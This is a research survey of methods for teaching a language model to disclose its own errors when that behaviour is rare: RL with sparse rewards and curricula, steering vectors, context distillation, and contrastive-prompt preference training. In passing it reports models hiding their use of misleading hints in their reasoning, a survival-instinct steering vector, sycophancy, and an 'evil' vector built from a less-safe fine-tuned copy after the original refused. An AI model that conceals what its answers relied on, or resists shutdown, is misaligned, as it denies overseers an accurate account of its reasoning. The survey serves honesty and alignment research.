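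The last method, best-of-n-aware fine-tuning, trains the model to produce at least one correct answer in n attempts. It gives successes more weight on prompts where the model usually fails. With n = 8, as the success rate approaches zero, the weight on a success grows without limit and the weight on a failure approaches 7. When there are no successes, only the failure weight matters, so training keeps lowering the probability of whatever the model has just written. This also led the model to output repeated characters. Limiting the weights and strengthening the KL penalty made training more stable, but the model still didn't learn the task.

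The researchers did not use SFT on written reasoning traces, which might have produced a first success, because they wanted to test methods that start without one.

### Why only some easier graphs helped

The same plain RL worked once half of the training graphs had five branches of five nodes. A model trained only on these smaller graphs solved about 65% of the large ones. If a developer then added large graphs to the training, RL would already have plenty of successes to reinforce.

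To solve a large graph, a model has to follow a branch to its end without inventing a connection, then go back and try another if the endpoint is wrong, for up to ten branches. A model that solves a graph with five branches of five nodes is rewarded for this whole procedure on a smaller scale.

Two kinds of easier graphs didn't help, and both required only part of the procedure. Graphs with two branches of five nodes required checking only two branches, and graphs with five branches of two nodes required only a simple lookup. In both cases, the training reward leveled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the large graphs.

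*RL Grokking Recipe* found the same thing with two kinds of practice puzzles of similar difficulty. The target puzzles asked whether a tape contained a particular sequence of colors. Practice on matching more general color patterns led to near-complete success on the target puzzles, but practice on reading the colors as binary digits and comparing the resulting numbers did not.

A developer may not know in advance which easier examples require the right procedure. Prakash and Buvanesh found that an equal mix of all four kinds of graph also worked, even though it included the unhelpful ones. For disclosure, the equivalent of the five-by-five graphs might be short calculations in which the model has to find and report its own error. Conversations in which the user points out the error would be more like the graphs with short branches, because the model could learn to agree without checking.

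### Two kinds of partial credit

Dense reward seems to work in one set of experiments and fail in the other, but the two sets calculated it from different things. The share of tests passed, the edit distance and the list of solution steps are all used to score the answer itself, so two failed answers can get different scores and RL can learn from the difference. VinePPO's scores come from the model's later successes. If the model never succeeds, every step gets the same score, which leaves RL no difference to learn from.

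Suppose a model never discloses its errors but rechecks its work in 5% of answers. A checker that looks for a repeated calculation can reward those answers immediately. A method that estimates how much rechecking raises the chance of disclosure would give no reward, because that chance is still close to zero after a recheck.

A score from outside the model is not always enough. The provers in the graph experiment gave scores for steps that didn't lead the model to a solution, and the partial credit for the AIME problem stopped one step too early. Partial credit has to differ among the answers the model already gives, and earning more of it has to bring the model close enough to a full solution that it sometimes finds one.

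### Does RL only amplify what a model already does?

These experiments are part of a dispute about whether RL teaches models anything new or only makes existing behaviors more common. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. By the same formula as for best-of-n, a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but at 0.01% the chance is 2.5%.

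Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models' performance on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning before and after RL. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the original could also solve nearly every problem that a trained model solved.

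RL can raise a model's average success while narrowing the range of problems it solves. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. Its average success with one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern during training, when success with one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

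Lucky guesses could explain some of the original models' successes. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 problems that an original model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of these problems, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. Their claim that the original model already contains the trained model's reasoning has weaker support, because it relies partly on the probability the original model assigned to the trained model's answers to just two problems.

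More recent studies have also found that RL teaches models little that is new. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with the models they started from. Problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the improvement, after subtracting the reverse cases. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and the result held up for about five of them (3.5%). However, all the original models already wrote out long reasoning, which most had learned from stronger models, so RL may have had less to add than it would in a less capable model.

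*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a model answered correctly only after RL. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But its average success rate on them was 23.5%, so we can learn almost nothing about rare behaviors from this finding.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, set the base rate of a whole strategy. They used arithmetic puzzles that a model could solve by working forward from the start or backward from the result. Some copies of the model learned one strategy through SFT, and others learned both and chose between them at random. After RL on longer puzzles, the copies with both strategies solved at least 95%, because they learned which strategy suited which puzzle. The forward-only copies leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only ones at about 50%. RL had successes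 to reinforce in the single-strategy copies too, but none of them discovered the strategy it lacked.

### The evidence that RL can add something

According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), evidence against the amplification view would require a trained model to solve problems that the original fails to solve with the same large number of attempts.

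In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on single steps that rewrite one string of symbols as another, then used RL to teach it to reduce a long string to one symbol within a fixed length of output. The harder problems left no room to write out every step, so the model had to combine several steps into one. Before RL, the model failed all 32 of the hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

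Because the researchers had written the rules and the training data, they could check every step the model took. The reward applied only to the final symbol, and 60% of the training problems were easy enough to solve with ordinary steps. At first, RL made the ordinary steps more common. Valid combined steps began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about 12,500 they were more common than ordinary ones.

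They also tried training only on the model's successful answers. This worked better at first but then stopped improving, because it reinforced invalid shortcuts that appeared in some of those answers. RL avoided this by also using the failures. Suppose four of 16 answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and nine of the 12 failures. Imitating the successes teaches the model to use the shortcut about half the time. RL makes the shortcut less likely, because it appears in 75% of the failures but only 50% of the successes.

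Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model individual functions that transform text, then used RL on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle combinations it hadn't seen, including longer ones. Training it to predict the text of the same data did not have this effect, and they report that RL on the individual functions alone didn't either. They argue that when researchers test RL on problems the original model already solves fairly often, it appears merely to reorder existing answers.

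The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Yuan and colleagues call combining known functions a new skill, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat chaining known steps as an improvement to an existing strategy.

Some of the evidence for new abilities is weak because the samples are small. *KARL* (2026) reports that, after RL, an agent did better with two attempts than the original agent did with 16, and solved some training prompts that the original had failed 16 times. But a model that fails a prompt 16 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 17% on it, by the same 95% bound as before.

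The result of a pass@k test also depends on which model the researchers start with and how they sample from it:

- *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that on competition mathematics the original model overtook the trained one at 7 billion parameters but not at 32 billion, and that the measure was sensitive to sampling settings.
- In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL raised pass@32 when researchers applied it directly to a partly pretrained model, and lowered it when they ran SFT first.
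- *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes RL on a model with a trillion parameters. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while success with one attempt kept rising.

If a behavior already occurs in 1% of answers, a developer only needs to make it more common, and both sides agree that RL can do that. The dispute matters for behaviors too rare to appear in training samples. The strongest evidence of new abilities comes from experiments that supplied easier problems, partial credit or the component skills. In both the graph and the robot experiments, plain RL with a sparse reward failed when it was applied only to problems the model never solved.

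Easier problems help only if what the model learns carries over to harder ones. In a small physics experiment, Yang found that RL raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had solved it at least once. The same procedure works on small and large graphs, but each physics problem may need its own setup. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly argues that the result of RL can depend on which component skills a model has, which missing skill holds it back, and whether it ever produces a full solution.

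### From toy targets to honesty

Some of these results should apply to honesty because RL uses only the sampled answers and their scores. RL can't reinforce disclosure using a group of answers that contains none, just as it can't reinforce the film quotation using a group without it. The exact rates at which RL succeeded are less likely to apply, since they differed even between the quotation and the AIME problem.

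The reasons for a low base rate may also differ. The model in the graph experiment couldn't do the task, but a model that doesn't disclose an error may still recognize it, as Yang and Jia's did, which could make disclosure easier to teach. In the experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, a model that already had two strategies quickly learned when to use each. If a model discloses errors in some situations, RL may only need to teach it to do so in others.

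Honesty is harder to score. A program can check whether an answer contains a quotation, but a disclosure is honest only if there was an error and the model had some basis for reporting it. In the experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, RL suppressed invalid shortcuts because they were more common in failed answers. Baseless apologies would not be more common in failed answers if the scorer accepted them, so RL would reinforce them along with the honest ones.

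Honesty also has to extend to situations the developer didn't train on. The quotation and AIME experiments tested models on the same target they were rewarded for. *RL Grokking Recipe* tested a wider range of problems in a separate experiment, in which a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL, it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined skills it had practiced separately, but almost none that involved qualitatively different motion. A model trained to disclose arithmetic and coding errors might likewise disclose its errors on a task that involves both, but not mention that it misread a user's instructions.

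Researchers could test this more directly by fine-tuning copies of one model to disclose real errors at starting rates from 0.01% to 10%, then running the same RL on each copy. They would then count missed errors and false admissions in kinds of work that appeared in neither stage of training. Verifying the lowest starting rate would take about 100,000 answers, which would contain only ten disclosures on average.

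## Steering vectors built from prompted or forced contrasts

RL can only reinforce a disclosure that the model produces. Steering vectors avoid this limit because a model's activations can be measured on any text it is given, including text it would almost never write. So researchers can supply a few hundred examples instead of searching for disclosures the model made on its own.

### Building a vector and adding it

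A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, a list of several thousand numbers for each token. To build a steering vector, researchers run the model on texts that show the behavior and on similar texts that don't, and record the residual stream at one layer. They average each set of recordings and subtract the second average from the first. While the model writes, they add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at the same layer for each new token, without changing the model's weights.

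Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and researchers recorded it for two pairs of texts:

| | With disclosure | Without disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | (4, 3) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Second pair | (5, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Average | (4.5, 2) | (1.5, 1) | (3, 1) |

The steering vector is (3, 1). Suppose also that the later layers compute the log-odds of disclosure as three times the first number, minus the second, minus 12.7. A model at (1.5, 1) then has log-odds of −9.2, so it discloses about one time in 10,000, as in the running example. Adding the vector once moves the model to (4.5, 2) and raises the log-odds by 8, so it discloses 23% of the time. Adding half the vector gives 0.5%, and adding twice the vector gives 99.9%.

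Unlike the size of an RL update, this vector doesn't depend on the base rate.

Real models are not linear, so adding a large multiple of the vector can move the activations outside the range that later layers normally handle. In the example, adding the vector twice gives (7.5, 3), where the first number is higher than in any of the four recordings. The right amount to add also depends on the starting activations, and *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that adding a fixed amount ignores how much of the behavior is already present.

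### Where the positive examples come from

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the earliest version, activation addition, which needed just one pair of prompts. They subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from those on "Love" to get a vector that made its text more affectionate. They built another vector from "weddings" and a blank prompt. Adding it to GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raised the share of outputs containing a wedding-related word from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. The 2% starting rate is 200 times the one in the running example, and mentioning a wedding is much easier than noticing an error.

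A single pair gives a noisy vector, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs made from multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. They added "A" to one copy of the question and "B" to another, then recorded the activations at the letter. Because they supplied both letters, the method didn't depend on how often the model would have chosen either. For disclosure, a question could describe an earlier mistake and offer the choice of telling the user or carrying on.

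Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, use instructions instead. As Lambert explains, they require only a plain-language description of a trait. *Persona Matters* (2026) gives a typical recipe of five instructions that encourage the trait, five that encourage its opposite, and 20 questions. The model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a second model removes answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. This method works even if the model never shows the behavior spontaneously, as long as it does so on request.

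The contrasting text can also be written by someone other than the model. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200 prepared pairs of sentences for each personality trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure.

Prompting can fail when safety training leads a model to refuse. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to build an "evil" vector for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, but the model refused to write any of the evil examples. So they built the vector from a public copy that someone had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous. When they added it to the original model, the average evil score reached 62 out of 100, though scores varied widely between answers. They did not test random vectors of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the effect was specific to this direction. In some answers, the model still wrote in its reasoning that it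 was heading toward harmful content, and then avoided it.

### What the contrast encodes

A steering vector contains every average difference between the two sets of text, intended or not. With persona vectors, one set follows an instruction to show the trait and the other an instruction to avoid it. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) describes a common procedure in which researchers record the activations while the instruction is still in the model's context. The vector may then partly represent having received the instruction. If so, adding it would resemble prompting the model to disclose, and would provide little evidence about whether the model has any tendency to disclose unasked. Researchers could remove the instruction and record the activations while running the model again on the same answers, although the answers might still read as if the model were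 following an instruction.

Forcing the answer avoids the need for an instruction, but the vector can then capture the answer's letter as well as the behavior. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations for "A" and "B" always separated, whatever the letters stood for, while separation by behavior appeared only about a third of the way through the layers. If the disclosing answer were usually A, the vector would partly represent a preference for the letter A. Researchers can reduce this problem by making A and B the disclosing answer equally often.

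A steering vector also depends on the token position at which activations are recorded. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that recording at a fixed position often captured filler tokens or the end-of-text marker, so the researchers recorded at the closing parenthesis after the answer letter instead.

If the vector is built from text the model didn't write, it may represent reading about an error rather than disclosing one. A model that reads "I made a mistake above" needs to represent apologies and errors to predict the next words. Adding that representation may make it write about mistakes without checking for any. Steering can count as successful without requiring much of the output. For example, one output steered with the wedding vector was about an invented program called "Wedding Season".

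Some evidence suggests that steering vectors do more than substitute for an instruction. Panickssery and colleagues found that the average probability Llama 2 13B Chat gave to answers showing a survival instinct was 35% with neither an instruction nor a vector, 52% with an instruction, 63% with the vector, and 78% with both. For hallucination, the instruction had almost no effect, but the vector raised the probability from 54% to 78%. However, the researchers built these vectors from forced answer letters and also measured the effect by the probability of answer letters, so part of the gain could come from the shared format.

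Even a vector that works well doesn't identify the model's own representation of a behavior. In the two-number example, (4, 4) raises the log-odds by 8, as (3, 1) does, because raising the second number three times as much as the first doesn't change the later layers' output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) proved in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that whenever such directions exist, infinitely many vectors have the same effect, at least for small changes. These directions can differ between prompts, so two vectors that have the same effect on one prompt may have different effects on another.

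Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. They built vectors for five traits by two methods, and the outputs differed little even when the vectors pointed in quite different directions. But the outputs would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

### How often steering pushes the wrong way

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested forced-answer vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behavior and attitudes. For each set, Braun built a vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Braun measured the logit difference, the score of the answer that matches the behavior minus the score of the other answer. The vectors raised this difference on average but lowered it for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the set.

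More data would probably not have helped, because for most sets a vector built from 150 pairs pointed in nearly the same direction as one built from 500.

Two geometric measurements predicted which vectors would work. The first is how closely the differences for individual pairs align with their average. In the example above, (3, 2) and (3, 0) point in nearly the same direction as their average, (3, 1). If the second pair were reversed, its difference would be (−3, 0) and the average would be (0, 1), which is much shorter than either difference. Adding this average would lower the log-odds of disclosure by 1. In Braun's most steerable sets, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, while in the least steerable sets they were more than four times as long because they largely canceled out.

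The second predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the vector. Braun measured this as the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread around them. When the two groups overlap, shifting an activation by a fixed amount doesn't reliably move it from one group to the other.

Both predictors are correlations from a single model. Braun interprets them to mean that the model doesn't represent some behaviors along one direction, so no single vector can control those behaviors well. A developer can compute both predictors as an easy first check before steering anything.

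Braun also tried to improve the positive examples, using seven prompt types that each had a different combination of a forced answer, an instruction and five worked examples. If a forced letter had been too weak to bring out the behavior, the richer prompts should have produced better vectors. None of the seven was clearly better than the others, and steering moved 29% to 43% of questions the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. Behaviors that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy to steer with the others. However, every test question used the format of the simplest forced-answer prompts, which may have hidden an advantage of the richer ones.

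For the same behavior, the cosine similarity between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86. Prompts with an instruction and no forced answer gave highly consistent vectors from as few as ten pairs, but these vectors steered no better. One likely reason is that every pair contained the same instructions, so the differences had the instructions in common as well as the behavior. Close agreement between pairs may therefore help predict which behaviors will steer well with one prompt type, but it may be misleading for comparing prompt types.

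Braun also cites Tan and colleagues (2024), who found that vectors carried over to new prompts best when the model already tended to show the behavior. If that holds generally, steering will be least reliable for the behaviors that are hardest to get in other ways.

### Steering a model to mention its hints

The closest test to the running example concerns a different kind of disclosure. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, then checked whether the models mentioned the hint in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. The four hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a clue to how the grader worked, and a tip from someone with improper access.

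Before steering, the three models already mentioned the hint in 47% to 52% of cases on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. That is about 5,000 times the starting rate in the running example, so the study tests whether steering can strengthen an existing behavior.

Steering reliably increased mentions only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. In Gemma-3 4B, the change was close to zero on all three sets of questions. In Qwen-3.5 9B, mentions increased slightly with some hints on GPQA, but not on the other two sets. Each model had its own vectors, so these results don't show whether a vector built for one model would work in another.

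The table shows the results for Gemma-3 12B with the professor hint. "Hidden use" is the share of hint-matching answers whose reasoning didn't mention the hint.

| Questions | Started mentioning the hint | Stopped mentioning it | Net change | Hidden use before | Hidden use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 29% | 3% | +26 points | 31% | 5% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 13% | 3% | +10 points | 33% | 23% |
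| GPQA (graduate science) | 22% | 16% | +6 points | 39% | 37% |

On GPQA, steering changed the behavior in 38% of cases, but many of the changes canceled out. With the grader hint, the model started mentioning the hint in 15% of cases and stopped in another 15%, so counting only the improvements would badly overstate the effect.

Vectors transferred well between hints and between sets of questions. A vector built from one hint worked about as well on a second hint as the second hint's own vector. Qwen's vectors from MMLU and BBH, which had no effect on their own questions, increased mentions on GPQA. The effect depended on which hint and questions the researchers applied the vector to, and hardly at all on which ones they had built it from. Some of this pattern came from testing on the same questions, but it remained, with weaker correlations, when they split the questions into separate halves.

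The source of the positive text also made little difference. The researchers built one vector from the model's own reasoning, sorted by whether it mentioned the hint, and another from templated text that did or didn't mention it. They found two more by searching for vectors that made chosen sentences more likely. On MMLU, all four vectors made Gemma-3 12B mention the hint more often, by 24 to 28 points. The templated text is the most encouraging result for a developer with no natural disclosures to work from, because it required no samples from the model.

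It is less clear what these vectors represent. The two vectors found by search were almost perpendicular to the other two, yet had similar effects. Tripling the strength also made almost no difference, with gains on MMLU of 28, 26 and 28 points at the three strengths tested. If a vector controlled how honest the model was, increasing its strength should have increased the effect, unless even the weakest setting had already produced the maximum effect. Testing random vectors of the same length would show whether almost any disturbance at these layers makes the model mention more of its prompt.

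Gemma-3 12B chose the hinted answer about as often with steering as without it. The researchers could therefore rule out that steering increased mentions of the hint by drawing the model's attention to it and making the model follow it more often. On GPQA, though, mentions of the professor rose while hidden use of the hint barely fell, so the model may have been mentioning a hint it hadn't relied on, which would be like apologizing for an error it hadn't made.

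The researchers chose a different layer for each set of questions, based on the same questions they later used to test the steering. The larger effect on MMLU could therefore be due to the questions, the layer or both.

### From answer scores to open-ended behavior

Braun's logit difference is the log-odds of one answer letter against another, so the same increase changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting probability. In the six most steerable sets, the average increase was between 2.1 and 3.2. An increase of 3.2 multiplies the odds by about 25, which would take a behavior from 50% to 96%, but from 0.01% to only 0.2%. The average logit difference alone doesn't show how many answers changed, and when a question's logit difference moved the wrong way, the shift may have been too small to change the answer.

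A forced choice also excludes most of a model's possible responses. In a conversation, the user offers no list of options, and a model that doesn't disclose an error usually continues with the task. A steering vector can widen the probability gap between two answer letters while making both less likely than some third response, as DPO can with a chosen and a rejected answer. The forced-choice question also brings up the subject of disclosure. A model that selects "I would tell the user" has described its conduct, but may still fail to disclose a real error.

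Panickssery and colleagues therefore also tested their vectors on open-ended questions, with GPT-4 rating the answers from 1 to 10. Steering moved the ratings in the intended direction for all seven behaviors, including sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. But when the 13-billion-parameter model had to answer with a letter, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 63% to 60%. Forced answers can thus miss an effect as well as exaggerate one. The open-ended tests also showed that larger multiples of the vector made the writing worse, which letter scores would not show.

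A steering vector can have a weaker effect when the task changes. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built 36 vectors for writing styles from short questions, then used them on summaries and emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, though some became stronger. They scored the new tasks with a different model and scale, so some of the change may have come from the scoring.

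Combining vectors is also difficult. Turner and colleagues suggested that steering might jointly activate two abilities that a model never uses together, such as eloquence and mathematics, even if no prompt could. Zeng and colleagues later steered Qwen3-8B with every pair from a list of 19 traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 of the 171 pairs, one weakened substantially in 67, and both did in the other 40. These were personality traits and styles, so the experiment is only an indirect test of combining skills. Still, it suggests that developers can't assume a vector for checking work and another for candor would together produce disclosure.

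Subbiah and colleagues found that a formal tone and bullet points, which affect a whole text, were among the easiest styles to steer. Rhyme was among the hardest, and they note that it matters mostly at the ends of lines. Disclosure is similar, because it belongs only at particular points and only when there is an error. The usual steering method, however, adds the same vector to every token.

In the two-number example, suppose the model admits an error after one in 10,000 wrong answers and one in 100,000 correct ones, and gives ten correct answers for every wrong one. True and false admissions are then equally common. Raising the log-odds of an admission by 8 in both cases increases the rates to 23% after wrong answers and 2.9% after correct ones. The model would then make 29 false admissions for every 23 true ones, so it would admit errors far more often without being any better at recognizing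 them.

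## Training on responses that a prompt produced

Written responses are easier to control than steering vectors because a developer can check each one, discard the false admissions and train the model on the rest. The simplest way to get enough disclosures is to add an instruction asking for them, then delete that instruction before training.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 conversations, and the assistant made an error earlier in half of them. At the base rate of one disclosure in 10,000 responses, sampling one response to each conversation would probably yield no disclosures. The developer then adds the instruction "check your earlier replies and tell the user about any mistake." If the model now discloses 60% of the real errors and admits to a nonexistent error in 10% of the other conversations, the developer gets 600 true disclosures and 100 false admissions. Without the instruction, getting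 600 disclosures would take about 6 million responses.

The developer discards the 100 false admissions and the 400 responses that missed an error. This leaves 600 disclosures and 900 ordinary responses to conversations without an error, which teach the model not to admit an error when there is none. Anthropic has used injected system prompts in training Claude, and other researchers have distilled a written constitution into a model to make it risk-averse.

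### Context distillation

The basic form of this method is context distillation, in which the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the prompt (*Doc-to-LoRA*, 2026). Safety instructions are good candidates for it because they would otherwise have to be in the prompt of every conversation.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) used the method to teach a model both instructions and worked examples. On the task of turning questions into database queries, distilling the examples beat ordinary training on them by 9%. The teacher could reason in writing before it answered, while the student learned to give only the final answer. Leaving out the reasoning would be risky when teaching disclosure. If the teacher finds an error by redoing a calculation, but the training example contains only the admission, the student may learn to admit errors without checking for them.

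The student can learn from the teacher's sampled text, as in ordinary SFT, or it can learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the loss for the second option. For a response y to a conversation x, it is

loss = (1/|y|) Σᵢ KL( π(· | c, x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ π_θ(· | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ).

Here c is the prompt, |y| is the number of tokens in the response, y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the response before token i, π is the teacher and π_θ is the student. In off-policy context distillation, the teacher generates the responses with the prompt in its context, and in on-policy context distillation, the student generates them without the prompt.

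On-policy distillation can teach disclosure even though the student almost never discloses, because the loss compares the two models' probabilities for all tokens, including those the student didn't choose. Suppose that, where a disclosure could begin, the teacher starts one with probability 60% and the student with probability 0.01%. In the one-parameter policy from the section on mathematics, the slope of the loss is the difference between these probabilities, about 0.6, even if the student wrote something else.

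This depends on the direction of the KL divergence. If the developer swaps the teacher and student in the formula, the student's probabilities weight the comparison, and the slope shrinks to about 0.001. In either direction, the student is not trained to finish a disclosure until it has started one.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that the on-policy version did better than the off-policy one on mathematics and text games, and better preserved performance on a separate instruction-following test. The behavior in these experiments wasn't rare to begin with. The extra context raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 6.3% to 31.4% in Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid safely, and a 4-billion-parameter model's from 9.4% to 48.4% in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

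Most of the early work used single exchanges. *SkillCore* (2026) describes newer versions for long tasks in which a model uses tools and a user may not see an error unless the model reports it.

### Pairs from two opposite prompts

Context distillation trains only on good responses, while preference learning also needs worse ones to compare them with. One way to get these pairs without human labeling is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model writes two responses to the same prompt and a model judges which is better. In the running example, only about one pair in 5,000 would contain a disclosure, so the judge would almost always be comparing the responses on other qualities.

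Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, instead used a positive prompt that asks for the wanted quality and a negative prompt that asks for its opposite. They label the response to the positive prompt as the better one, without a judge. If the positive prompt led to a disclosure 60% of the time and the negative prompt never did, 60% of the pairs would contain the right contrast. They recommend keeping the two prompts almost identical, for example by changing only "harmless" to "harmful", so that the responses differ in little besides that quality.

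They then trained a preference model on the pairs and used its scores for RL. They applied the method to LLaMA-7B, which had no earlier alignment training, on three tasks with about 40,000 prompts each. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained with RLAIF or context distillation. In some runs a 30-billion-parameter model generated the training data, but the model they trained always had 7 billion parameters.

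| Task | Size of model that generated the data | Preferred to RLAIF | Preferred to context distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 7B | 84.8% | 69.7% |
| Helpfulness | 7B | 85.4% | 89.5% |
| Story outlines | 7B | 78.5% | 71.8% |
| Harmlessness | 30B | 60.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness | 30B | 47.8% | 74.9% |
| Story outlines | 30B | 35.9% | 62.2% |

Human raters saw smaller differences. With data from the 7B model, they rated RLCD and context distillation almost equally harmless, giving RLCD 4.51 and context distillation 4.49 on a scale where the two scores add up to 9. With data from the 30B model, they rated RLCD equal to RLAIF or slightly better on every task.

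RLCD's advantage over RLAIF was largest with the smaller 7B model, probably because that model was a poor judge. The preference model trained on its judgments agreed with people on 35.6% of harmlessness comparisons, while RLCD's preference model agreed on 52.4%. Guessing would give 50%. When the researchers kept RLCD's pairs but had the 7B model relabel them, GPT-4 preferred the original method in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. With the 30B model, the two ways of labeling were about equal on that task, and relabeling was better for story outlines. A small model may therefore be better at writing contrasting responses when prompted to than at judging which of two responses is better.

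These comparisons show which of two outputs was better, but not how often the original model was harmless or helpful, so we can't tell from them how well RLCD would work for a rare behavior. The two prompts produce plenty of disclosures for training the preference model, but the last stage, RL, could fail because it samples from the model without either prompt. If only one answer in 10,000 contains a disclosure, there will seldom be one to reward. Training directly on the pairs with DPO avoids this problem.

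### When the positive prompt doesn't work

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used DPO and raised another objection to RLCD, which is that a positive prompt makes a good response more likely but doesn't guarantee one. In the running example, 40% of the responses to the positive prompt would contain no disclosure, but RLCD would still label them as better.

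Their solution is for the model to score each pair using its own probabilities. Let a₁ be the response to the positive prompt p₊, a₂ the response to the negative prompt p₋, and q the user's question. The score is

R = log[π(a₁ | p₊, q)/π(a₁ | p₋, q)] − log[π(a₂ | p₊, q)/π(a₂ | p₋, q)].

Suppose a₁ contains a disclosure and has a log-probability of −40 under the positive prompt and −52 under the negative one, while a₂ contains no disclosure and has log-probabilities of −30 and −25. The score is 12 − (−5) = 17. If a₁ also contained no disclosure and had log-probabilities of −31 and −27, the score would be −4 − (−5) = 1.

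Liu and colleagues multiply this score by a constant β₁ and subtract it inside the DPO loss, after limiting extreme values:

loss = −log σ(β [log(π_θ(a₁)/π₀(a₁)) − log(π_θ(a₂)/π₀(a₂))] − β₁R).

The bracket is zero at the start of training, so the strength of the first update is proportional to σ(β₁R). If β₁ were 0.1, this weight would be 0.85 for the pair with a disclosure and 0.52 for the pair without one. The mislabeled pair has less influence, but it still pushes the model toward a response with no disclosure.

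In tests with Llama 2 7B on a safety dataset, the score helped predict which response GPT-4 would prefer. GPT-4 preferred the positive prompt's response in only 35% of pairs with scores between 0 and 10, but in 80% of pairs with scores above 30. The sign of the score agreed with GPT-4's choice on 77% of pairs that the model had written, compared with 56% when the same model stated its judgment in words. Agreement was only 54% on text from other sources, so the score would be a poor way to grade disclosures from another model.

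The final model beat one trained with RLCD in 43% of comparisons and lost in 25%. Most of the benefit came from using two prompts. The final model won 53% to 24% against a version trained on pairs generated from a single prompt, but only 30% to 17% against a version trained without the score. It also won 47% to 18% against the original model given the positive prompt, so training on pairs can improve a model's responses more than prompting does.

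The score measures how well a response fits one prompt rather than the other, not whether it is true. An apology for a mistake the model never made also fits an instruction to admit mistakes, so a developer would still need to check each disclosure against the conversation.

### Prompts that supply successes for RL

Prompts can also help during RL, when a group of answers would otherwise contain no success to reinforce. *P^2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used them for mathematics problems that the model solved in at most one of six attempts. After each pass through the training data, a search algorithm rewrote the prompts based on the model's failures and kept those that led to more correct solutions. In the next pass, the model attempted the hard problems with these prompts, but the update changed the probability of each attempt given only the original problem.

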